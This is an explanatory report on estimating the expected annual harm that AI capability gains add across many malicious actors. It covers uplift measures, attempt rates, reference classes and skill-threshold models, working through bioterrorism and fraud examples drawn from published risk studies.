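# Estimating the total harm from small AI capability gains spread across many malicious actors

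## How a small gain per person becomes a large expected harm

Misuse risk models for artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the yearly harm, in deaths or money, that people do with help from an AI system. The published models discussed here cover biological attacks and cybercrime. Their method comes from older industries with rare and costly accidents, such as nuclear power. Modelers split the path to harm into steps, estimate each step, and multiply the estimates.

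Expected harm depends on the number of people with access to an AI system multiplied by the average increase in each person's chance of a successful attack and by the damage a success does, so a small increase per person can produce a large total. The system may leave almost every would-be attacker as unsuccessful as before and still add thousands of expected deaths a year if enough people have access to it or a single success does enough damage.

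Developers want harm estimates because a test score alone does not settle whether a model is safe to release or which safeguards it needs. Lawmakers want them because company tests mostly measure capability, while statutes such as California's SB-53 define catastrophic risk by an amount of harm (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). SB-53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

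### Terms and formula

An *actor* is a person or small group who might attempt an attack. A *capable actor* is one who could carry out the attack if they tried, whether or not they want to. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in the volume of attacks, from access to an AI system, and it is always relative to a baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures it against what the same person could do with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. By this measure, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

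Three more terms are inputs to the sum. The *attempt rate* is the share of a group that makes a serious attempt in a year; for crimes that one person commits over and over, it is the number of attempts per person per year. The *success probability* is the chance that one attempt achieves its technical and operational aims. *Severity* is the harm done by one successful attack, in deaths or money. Then:

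expected annual harm = the sum, over all groups of actors, of (number of people × attempt rate × success probability × severity)

*Expected annual harm* is the average harm across all the outcomes possible in a year, weighted by their probability. The sum runs over groups because a trained biologist and a school-leaver start with different chances of success, and the same AI system may help one far more than the other.

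Estimators calculate the total expected harm twice, once with the AI capability in question and once without it. The figure without it is the *baseline*, and subtracting the baseline from the other figure gives the *added harm*. The result depends on which baseline they choose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a world with negligible or no use of AI, which yields the effect of AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release another model would need a baseline in which attackers already have the older models, and the added harm would usually be smaller.

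Modellers break expected harm into different factors. Anterola and colleagues multiply attempts per year by success probability and by harm per success. Murray and colleagues split attempts into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, since AI could both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones. The total is the same either way, as long as each step is counted once. When AI turns a novice into a capable actor, a modeller can either add an actor or raise the success probability, but the usual mistake is to do both, which counts the same gain twice.

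### A rare attack that kills many people

In an invented example, 200 million people have the education and money to attempt a certain kind of mass-casualty attack, and one in 10 million of them makes a serious attempt each year, for a total of 20 attempts a year. Without AI, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so the expected number of successes is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. Each success kills 100,000 people, so the baseline is 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year.

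If an AI system raises the success probability to 0.2%, while the number of would-be attackers and the deaths per successful attack stay the same, expected successes rise to 0.04 a year and expected deaths rise to 4,000 a year. The AI system therefore adds 2,000 expected deaths a year.

Little has changed for the attackers, since 998 of every 1,000 attempts fail, compared with 999 before. But a successful attempt kills 100,000 people, so raising the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points adds 100 expected deaths per attempt. With 20 attempts a year, that amounts to 2,000 additional expected deaths annually.

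The increase looks much smaller when measured as the chance that at least one attack succeeds in a given year. If attempts succeed or fail independently, that chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰, about 2%, without AI and 1 − 0.998²⁰, about 4%, with it. The same change can be described as two thousand more expected deaths a year or as a drop from 98% to 96% in the chance of a year without a successful attack.

In that world, nearly every year has no deaths and a very few have 100,000, so no year has the expected 2,000. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. They thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because an unlikely disaster and a likely nuisance can have the same product. They instead defined risk as the whole curve of possible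 damages and their probabilities, of which the average gives only partial information. A practical way to avoid hiding this difference is to report expected annual harm together with the chance of any event and the severity of one.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, considers epidemics started by lone attackers. Righetti estimates that if AI systems reached two specified levels of capability and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

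### Frequent crimes that each cost little

The same formula applies to fraud, with very different numbers. Suppose 100,000 offenders each make 1,000 attempts a year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, costing the victim $1,000. That makes 100 million attempts, 100,000 successes and $100 million in losses a year. If an AI system improves the offenders' messages slightly and raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, annual losses rise to $110 million.

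Here the gain on one attempt is worth ten cents, but offenders make 100 million attempts a year, so the total is $10 million a year. A small gain per person can therefore grow into a large total either because the stakes of each attempt are high or because there are many attempts. The record of harm looks very different in the two cases, since frequent low-stakes attempts cause losses every year, while rare high-stakes ones can leave long stretches with none.

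### What experience can check

It would be hard to tell from history whether AI had doubled the success probability of the rare attack. The probability of a decade without an attack is 82% without the AI gain and 67% with it, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence that the gain is absent. An attack during the decade would also be weak evidence, since its probability is 18% without the gain and 33% with it. It would take about 150 quiet years before the evidence favoured "no gain" by twenty to one, and by then the AI systems and the attackers would no longer be the ones in the model.

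*Rare Events* (2009), a study that the JASON group of scientific advisers wrote for the US Department of Defense, states that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated one. Murray and colleagues concede part of this, writing that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, because thirty years without an event rule out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above roughly 10% a year, and both 2% and 4% are well below that.

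Data on smaller incidents can partly make up for the scarcity of data on large attacks. JASON suggests collecting records of hoaxes, failed plots and minor attacks and checking whether their frequency helps estimate the chance of a large one. JASON also notes that it is hard to know whether the small events and the large one belong to the same distribution. Even with a long list of past attacks, estimates for the largest events remain uncertain. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) observes that because large events are rare, the data fluctuate most where accuracy matters most.

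It is also hard to measure such a low success probability by experiment. A randomised trial would need more than 23,000 people in each arm to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Researchers therefore test easier parts of the task and extrapolate from the results to the whole task.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a *frequency*, which is a measurable result of repeated trials, from a *probability*, which is a degree of belief stated as a number. The fraud model's 0.1% is a frequency, which anyone with enough case records could count. For the rare attack, 0.1% is a probability, and two experts who disagree about it may have no records with which to settle the disagreement. Kaplan and Garrick still supported using numbers in such cases, arguing that probability is all there is to use where data are lacking.

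In the fraud case, random variation would barely obscure the AI gain, because it would move the count of 100,000 successes a year by a few hundred, while the AI gain adds 10,000. Murray and colleagues make the general point with a larger effect. They say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the year-on-year harm figures show no rise, analysts know that something in the model needs review.

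The weakest part of such an estimate is the measurement of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Anterola and colleagues quote an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval (the range that the estimators think has a 90% chance of containing the true value) from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A 10% rise in damage would be too small to detect in an estimate with an interval that wide. It could still show up in a single data series collected the same way every year, but that series alone could not be used to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as more people shopping online.

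### Multiples and percentage points

For the rare attack, AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. This can be described as a relative gain (the chance doubles), which sounds alarming, or as an absolute gain (0.1 percentage points), which sounds negligible. Either figure can be used to calculate the added harm. If everything else stays fixed, added harm equals baseline harm × (multiple − 1), or equivalently, attempts × point gain × severity.

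An uplift percentage is ambiguous unless it is labeled as a relative increase or as percentage points. "A 10% uplift" in the rare attack could mean that 0.1% becomes 0.11%, which gives 2,200 expected deaths a year, or that 0.1% rises by ten percentage points to 10.1%, which gives 202,000.

Trial results show how much the two measures can differ. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory. All of them had internet access, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. The table lists two of the trial's results beside the invented cases.

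| Case | Without AI | With AI | Multiple | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare attack (invented) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Fraud (invented) | 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1 | +0.01 |
| Growing cells, Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.5 |
| Three-task sequence, Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

The cell-growing result has by far the largest percentage-point gain but a smaller multiple than the rare attack. The three-task sequence had only five successes in one arm and four in the other, so its apparent decline means little. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold gain for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Applying that interval to the rare attack, purely as arithmetic, gives a range from about 1,500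 expected deaths a year, which is below the baseline, to about 5,200.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the multiple as the main measure of uplift. It has no units, so researchers can compare studies that score performance in different ways, and people without technical training grasp it quickly. When the starting chance is zero, the multiple becomes infinite, which they treat as a useful warning that AI has given someone an ability they lacked. It does work as a warning, but an infinite multiple is useless for estimating harm, because it results whether the chance rises from zero to one in a million or from zero to one in two.

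A multiple measured on one task is also a poor guide to the multiple on another. A success probability that starts at 55% cannot double, while one that starts at 0.1% could rise a hundredfold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it on computer-based biology problems. Multiplying the 2,000 baseline deaths by 4.16 would mean assuming that a gain in accuracy on set problems carries over in full to a complete attack, and the much smaller laboratory gain is a reason to doubt that.

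### Four channels

In both invented cases, AI changes only the probability that an attempt succeeds. In practice, it can also increase the number of actors, the number of attempts each actor makes, and the severity of a successful attack. Expected harm is the product of all four terms, so modest increases compound. If each term rose by 20% for the rare attack, expected deaths would go from 2,000 to about 4,150 a year, slightly more than if the success probability alone had doubled.

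Which channel matters most seems to depend on the crime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated all four channels for nine kinds of cyberattack. The largest contributor varied, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. They also separate out "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger, richer or better-defended victims, which can raise severity without any change in technique. In their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the volume and success of attacks but hold the harm per success fixed.

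AI can also lower risk through the same channels. In two of the nine cyber scenarios, the estimated risk fell with late-2025 AI, partly because the AI models standing in for expert estimators predicted that the tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues suspect that some of the drop came from how those models expressed uncertainty.

Each channel needs its own evidence. A laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran provides evidence about only one factor in the product, the success probability. Because its participants are volunteers in a supervised laboratory, it can't be used to estimate how many people elsewhere would want to attack.

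## How many people could attack, and how many would try

A kind of attack may be rare because few people are able to carry it out or because few want to. An AI system that supplies the missing skill could make such attacks much more common in the first case but would change little in the second. The number of past attacks a year is consistent with either explanation, so analysts first count the people able to attack and then estimate the attempt rate separately.

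### Counting the people

In the model of epidemic attacks, Righetti counts groups of up to five people as lone attackers. He divides potential attackers into three populations: people with a doctorate in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else of working age. Righetti estimates that members of all three also need $10,000 to $100,000 for equipment. He starts with the US, where the data are good, and scales the count up to the world. Brackets in the table show 90% intervals.

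| Step | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly cohort | 2,600 (1,000–5,000) | 435,000 (350,000–500,000) | 4 million (3–5 million) |
| × effective number of cohorts | 16 (8–25) | 25 (20–30) | 40 (30–45) |
| × share with enough money | 0.6 (0.2–0.85) | 0.6 (0.2–0.85) | 0.3 (0.1–0.7) |
| × scaling from US to world | 3.5 (3–5) | 3.5 (3–5) | 4 (3–6) |
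| = calculated total | 100,000 (20,000–200,000) | 20 million (5–50 million) | 200 million (50–500 million) |
| Final estimate | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |

For STEM bachelors, the multiplication is 435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5, or about 23 million, which Righetti rounds to 20 million.

The ages from 20 to 64 span 45 graduating years, but in the late 1970s American universities produced only 35–40% as many STEM bachelor's graduates and biology PhDs as they do now. With this adjustment, the 45 years are equivalent to 28 present-day cohorts of STEM bachelor's graduates and 29 of biology PhDs. Righetti then discounts for skills that have faded or gone out of date, by 0.1–2% a year for bachelor's graduates and 0.5–5% for PhDs, which reduces the totals to 25 and 16 cohorts.

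The estimate of how many people have enough money is less certain. Righetti judges from survey data that about 75% of Americans have more than $10,000 to spend and about 50% have more than $100,000, and takes 60% as a compromise. Graduates are richer than average, which raises the share, but terrorists tend to be young and therefore poorer, which lowers it. Righetti gives the youth of known terrorists only half weight because two of the most relevant Americans were older. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was between 35 and 55 during his bombing campaign, and Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was 55.

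Most comparisons of graduates or wealth give multipliers between 2 and 7 for scaling a US figure to the world. The US awards about a third of all virology doctorates, for example, and produces about 15% of world output. Its share of the world's population, one twenty-fifth, would give a multiplier of 25, which is much too high because the US has a far larger share of the world's graduates and wealth.

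Righetti checked the totals against unpublished work by a biosecurity consulting firm and then raised the PhD figure from 100,000 to 150,000. Outsiders can't verify that adjustment, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties in the model.

The success probability also has to match the group being counted. The biologist Kevin Esvelt counted at least 500 new American experts a year, about a fifth of Righetti's number, because he included only people who probably have the necessary skills already. Righetti includes people who could acquire them with practice and uses a lower success probability to compensate. Either approach works, but combining Esvelt's count with Righetti's success probability would understate the number of capable actors about fivefold. In Righetti's model, the estimates of skill and operational success reduce the 220 million people in the table to about 89,000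 capable actors.

### From people to attempts

Righetti defines an attempt as at least one month of serious effort in a given year. The US has 50 to 80 homicides per million people a year. Attempts to start an epidemic are surely thousands of times rarer, but nobody can observe their rate directly. Righetti therefore asks whether epidemic terrorism is likely to be more or less common than the events in various *reference classes*, which are sets of comparable events with a known frequency. The rates below are per million person-years, where one person-year is one person for one year.

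| Reference class | Evidence | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| People who pursued biological agents other than toxins | 13 cases, 1993–2024, about half by graduates | 0.01 |
| Groups that might have chosen an epidemic weapon | about 2.5 cases, 1970–2024 | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 158, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
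| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6, 1970–2024 | 0.3 |
| Americans with extreme beliefs who act on them | online communities, opinion polls, crime data | 0.0005 |
| Survey answers for STEM bachelors | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | 0.1 |
| Survey answers for biology PhDs | the same survey | 10 |

The figure of 0.01 comes from a database of terrorists who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Righetti divides about 6.5 cases involving graduates by 21 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees over 30 years, which gives one case per 100 million person-years. Many of the graduates in those cases might never have chosen a contagious weapon, so the true rate could be lower, but the database probably omits many plots. Righetti assumes the two errors roughly cancel.

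Another estimate starts with people whose beliefs might lead them to approve of an epidemic. Righetti guesses from the size of online forums and search traffic that about 450,000 Americans hold misanthropic, radical environmentalist or apocalyptic beliefs that could justify one. Only a few per cent of them would endorse violence, few of those would act in any year, and only some of those who acted would choose a disease. The median result is one attempt every ten years among 210 million American adults. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because some attackers have no ideology.

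The survey answers are far higher. The participants, who included *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions), estimated what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. Two participants answered one in a thousand, which would be 150 attempts a year even if they meant only the biology PhDs. Righetti suspects some participants misread the question and uses the survey only as an upper bound.

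Righetti estimates 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biology PhDs (90% interval 0.03 to 3), 0.03 for people with STEM bachelor's degrees (0.003 to 0.3) and 0.01 for everyone else (0.003 to 0.3). Righetti gives PhDs the highest rate because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed at it. The interval for the STEM bachelor's rate spans a factor of 100, compared with a factor of four for the group's size.

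The rate for STEM bachelors, 0.03 per million, looks high against Righetti's own evidence. The main text gives 32 assassination plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, but the appendix gives one plot per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix's arithmetic is right, since an average of 175 million adults over almost 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, or a little over 400 million for each of the 32 plots. The 0.03 rate is also twice the rate of public mass shootings, although Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. The appendix's overall best guess is one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the model's rate and outside its interval.

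The higher figure may be defensible. The reference classes measure attempts among all graduates, while the model applies the rate only to those who could succeed, and they may well be more willing to try. But expected harm is proportional to the attempt rate, so using the appendix's lower figure would divide the STEM bachelors' part of the estimate by thirty.

### Attempts that nobody records

Public records probably miss many attempts. A plot abandoned after a few weeks leaves little trace, and police may choose not to publicise one they stop. In the US, state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin. The US has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it, over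 30 times as many.

A similar gap for epidemic weapons would raise a recorded rate of 0.01 per million to 0.3. It is doubtful that the ricin figure carries over, since it comes from a few specialists' impressions and concerns a different weapon. A rough check suggests that Righetti's chosen rates already include a large allowance for hidden attempts. Applied to everyone in the three groups, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in thirty years, while the database lists 13 people pursuing biological agents other than toxins over a similar period.

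Discovering hidden attempts does not always raise the estimate of harm. If an analyst takes both the attempt rate and the success probability from the same historical record, discovering 90 failed plots in addition to 10 known ones would multiply the attempt rate by ten and divide the success probability by ten, leaving the expected number of successes unchanged. Righetti's success probabilities come largely from other evidence, such as expert opinion on laboratory work, so extra attempts in that model raise the total without lowering the success probability.

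### Criminals who attack again and again

A serious attempt to start an epidemic could take someone most of a year, so a single rate of attempts per million people is adequate. Fraudsters and hackers may attack thousands of times, so for them it matters more to separate the number of actors from the number of attempts per actor, as Murray and colleagues do.

In the invented fraud case, 100,000 offenders make 1,000 attempts each, for a total of 100 million. A thousand offenders making 100,000 attempts each would produce the same total, but AI would affect the two populations differently. A tool that lets beginners write convincing messages mostly adds offenders, while one that automates sending mostly adds attempts per offender.

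Analysts also have to decide when an attempt begins. For some attacks, Murray and colleagues assume that the attacker has already completed the preparation, such as choosing a target and obtaining tools. Someone who fails during preparation is not counted as making an attempt, so the failure does not lower the success probability. Righetti starts counting much earlier, with a month of effort, and most of those attempts fail. Applying a success probability for prepared attackers to attempts counted from this earlier point would overstate the harm.

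Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each part of one attack model. The experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their answers also varied more when they considered more capable AI. AI models used in place of experts gave similar probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in the numbers of actors and attempts.

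### Why the attempt rate changes

People are more likely to try something when they expect it to work. Righetti compares someone who thinks a weapon would take a year to build, with a 1% chance of success, to someone who thinks it would take three months, with a 20% chance. The second person is presumably more likely to start.

In the earlier example of the rare attack, the number of attempts stayed fixed when AI doubled the chance of success. If the better odds also doubled the number of attempts, expected deaths would reach 8,000 a year, and the added harm would be 6,000 instead of 2,000. If AI left the real odds at 0.1% but twice as many people tried because they believed it had improved their chances, expected deaths would still rise to 4,000.

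Righetti assumes that attempt rates rise modestly as AI becomes more capable. In the scenario with more capable AI, the share of people with STEM bachelor's degrees who could succeed in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11%, and their attempt rate doubles to 0.06 per million. The rate for the "others" group also doubles, while the rate for biology PhDs stays at 0.3 per million. There is reason to expect an increase, but Righetti has no data on its size.

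Criminals are motivated by money, and in the invented fraud case, AI raises each offender's takings by 10%. If that attracted 10% more offenders, annual losses would rise from $100 million to $121 million, about twice the increase from the better success rate alone. Other responses limit the increase, because offenders run out of easy victims and banks spend more on prevention when losses grow. Multiplying fixed estimates of each factor leaves out these responses.

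Attackers also switch between weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, failed several times to make biological weapons before turning to sarin, a nerve gas. Righetti suggests that many people would give up on a biological weapon early, partly because easier methods, such as conventional explosives, are available. AI could weaken that reason for giving up by making biological weapons easier to build.

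*Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) quantifies such choices. Its model assigns each plot a cost and gives the lowest-cost plot the highest probability, but costlier plots keep some chance because terrorists misjudge costs. One parameter sets how well informed the terrorists are, from complete ignorance to perfect information. In a model of this type, lowering the cost of one kind of attack draws attackers away from the others, so the attempt rate for each kind depends on the costs of all of them.

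When an attacker switches methods, the added harm is the expected harm of the new attack minus that of the attack it replaces. Suppose someone abandons a bombing with a 50% chance of killing ten people for an attack with a 0.2% chance of killing 100,000. Expected deaths rise from 5 to 200. But if the attacker has been misled about the new method and its real chance of success is 0.002%, expected deaths fall from 5 to 2. A fraudster who moves from one scam to another that pays about as well adds almost nothing to total losses, even though a model of the new scam alone would show an increase.

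Attempts also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and some studies suggest that media coverage of shootings and suicides leads to imitation. A rate averaged over decades will be too high in a calm period and too low during a wave. Events that seem certain to start a wave may not. For example, COVID-19 does not appear to have increased the interest of ISIS or al-Qaeda in biological weapons.

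### Can a fixed probability describe an adversary?

These reactions are central to an older dispute about terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, objected that terrorists adapt. The committee saw problems with assigning probabilities to their actions and with using event trees, which divide an accident into branches and give each one a probability. It suggested other tools.

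Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the method against the committee. They argued that expected loss is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, a storm or a reactor failure.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quoted that argument to reject it. They criticized the formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences, which has the same structure as the formula for expected annual harm. They reasoned that a terrorist, unlike a storm, might read the forecast and act on it. If a defender publishes a ranking of five attacks by likelihood and the attacker deliberately chooses the middle one, publishing the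 ranking has made it wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will prove correct.

Their next example does not depend on a published ranking. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success or B with a 60% chance, and a success would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would cut the deaths from that attack to 100,000 if it succeeded, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker chooses the attack more likely to succeed, heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives on average and light protection against both saves 480,000. If the attacker can instead find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 on average, but light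 protection against both saves 576,000. The defender's best choice therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which can't be inferred from the two success probabilities.

Better information can reduce attempted attacks while increasing successful ones. An attacker who can test both plans in advance has a 28% chance of finding that neither will work, in which case no attack takes place. Brown and Cox describe this as the case of lowest risk to the defender. But every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so by their own figures the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can test nothing. A fall in the attempt rate therefore does not prove that risk has fallen if attackers have become better at discarding bad plans.

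Brown and Cox also showed how past success rates can mislead, using invented data in which elite terrorists mostly choose attack A and ordinary ones mostly choose attack B.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both kinds of terrorist. A's success rate in the bottom row is four times as high only because the most skilled people usually choose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes attackers towards B, their success rate will roughly double.

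Ezell and a colleague replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

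Brown and Cox are right that fixed probabilities can produce bad decisions, but most of their examples concern where to place defences, and some apply only weakly to the total harm that AI adds. An attacker cannot learn which targets to avoid from a worldwide attempt rate. Separating people by education, as Righetti does, also reduces the error in the table of elite and ordinary terrorists, to the extent that education captures the relevant skill. Switching remains a problem because a new safeguard or AI capability changes which attacks look attractive, and a rate from past cases reflects the choices people made before the change.

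Brown and Cox recommend planning for a range of attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. In their example of two attacks, that means light protection against both, because heavy protection against one leaves a million people exposed to the other. This method helps choose a defence, but it does not produce an estimate of expected annual harm that an analyst could compare with a threshold.

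Adversarial risk analysis derives the probability of an attack from a model of the attacker's decision. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) explains that a defender usually does not know an opponent's goals, resources or beliefs about the odds, but can assign probabilities to each. The defender then works out what the opponent would do in each case, which gives the probability of an attack. Game theory's usual treatment of incomplete information assumes that each side knows the other's starting beliefs, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption. Researchers have applied the method to piracy, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity.

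Modeling attackers' goals and beliefs requires more guesses. An analyst who can't say within a factor of 100 how many people would try to start an epidemic is unlikely to know what those people want and believe much better. Righetti proposes a smaller step for future work, a formal sub-model in which the attempt rate depends on the chance of success in the laboratory.

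## How skill is distributed and who crosses the threshold

The *skill threshold* is the level of ability an actor needs to succeed. Suppose an AI system makes everyone slightly more able. People far below the threshold still fail, and people above it could have succeeded anyway, so the new capable actors all come from those who were just below. Their number depends on how skill is distributed in the population. For attacks that very few people can carry out, it depends on the far upper tail of that distribution.

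### Two assumptions about the tail

The two cases in this subsection are illustrations with invented numbers. In the first, skill follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, and an actor has to be 4 standard deviations above the mean to succeed. About 32 people in a million are that able. If AI lowers the threshold to 3.75 standard deviations, which has the same effect as raising everyone's skill by a quarter of a standard deviation, about 88 in a million can succeed:

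P(Z > 3.75) / P(Z > 4) = 0.0000884 / 0.0000317 ≈ 2.8

In the second case, skill follows a power law, in which the share of people above a level x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. Power laws have much heavier tails than normal distributions. If that power is −1.5 and AI lowers the threshold by 10%, the capable share rises by about 17%, since 0.9^−1.5 ≈ 1.17.

If skill is normally distributed among 20 million people, the change raises the number of capable actors from about 630 to 1,770, a gain of some 1,100. If skill instead follows a power law and the number also starts at 630, it rises to about 740, a gain of about 110.

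A quarter of a standard deviation and a 10% cut aren't quite comparable, because they have no common unit. But the threshold in the power-law case would have to fall by half to match the 2.8-fold rise. A researcher who knew exactly how much AI lowered the threshold could still misestimate the number of new capable actors by a factor of ten, so the assumed shape of the tail matters as much as the measured gain.

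The position of the threshold matters too. Under a power law, lowering the threshold by 10% increases the number of people above it by 17%, wherever it starts. Under a normal distribution, lowering it by the same quarter of a standard deviation produces a larger proportional increase when the skill is rarer, but adds fewer people.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the mean) | Capable people per million, before | After a fall of 0.25 | Multiple | People added per million |
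|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 599,000 | 1.2 | 99,000 |
| 2 | 22,800 | 40,100 | 1.8 | 17,300 |
| 4 | 32 | 88 | 2.8 | 57 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would almost certainly include nobody close to a threshold at 4 standard deviations, so a modeller has to assume how much AI helps people near that threshold. They might gain more than the typical participant because they know enough to act on good advice, or less because they already know most of what they could learn from the AI system.

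### A chain of steps

A single threshold is a simplification, because an attack has several stages and ability only changes the odds of success at each. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model of this to find out whether the many people with few resources or the few actors with great resources pose the greater biological risk.

In their model, an actor has to pass N steps to get from intent to a biological event. Actors differ in power, and power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing a step is an S-shaped function of power: close to zero for the weakest actors, rising steeply in the middle and close to one for the strongest. For an actor of a given power the steps are independent, so the chance of passing all of them is the chance of passing one, multiplied by itself N times:

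successful actors with power x = (number of actors with power x) × (chance of passing one step at power x)^N

More powerful actors are rarer but more likely to succeed, and the number of steps determines which effect is larger. The table gives an invented example with three classes of actor, each ten times as powerful as the last. It assumes that every actor makes an attempt, that the number of actors follows a power law with exponent 1.5, and that an actor with power x passes a step with probability x/(x + 10).

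| Power | Number of actors | Chance of passing one step | Share of successes, 1 step | Share of successes, 3 steps | Share of successes, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9% | 84% | 14% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 31,600 | 50% | 15% | 72% | 7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% | 1% | 14% | 93% |
| Total successes | | | 108,000 | 5,450 | 416 |

With ten steps, the strongest class makes up a thousandth of the actors but achieves 93% of the successes. Sandberg and Nelson's main result is that if an event occurs, the perpetrator is likely to be highly powered, although low-powered actors are far more numerous. They also found that weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls. In the example, cutting the chain from ten steps to three raises total successes 13-fold, and the weakest class, which had almost no successes with ten steps, has as many as the strongest.

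An AI system could therefore change the risk by improving everyone's odds at each step, which moves actors along the S-shaped curve, or by carrying out whole steps for the user, which shortens the chain. Shortening the chain helps weak actors most because they are the most likely to fail at each step.

Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps of unequal difficulty and found that the hardest step is the main limit on actors. If every actor has a 99% chance of passing each of nine easy steps, those nine together stop only 9% of actors, so a harder tenth step mostly determines how many succeed. An AI system that guaranteed success at one of the easy steps would raise the number of successes by 1%.

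Who gets past a single hard step depends on how steeply the chance of success rises with resources. In the example above, an actor with ten times the resources is 32 times rarer but at most ten times as likely to pass the step, so weak actors account for most successes however hard the step is. If actors below a certain level of resources have almost no chance, only strong actors succeed.

### Montague's objection

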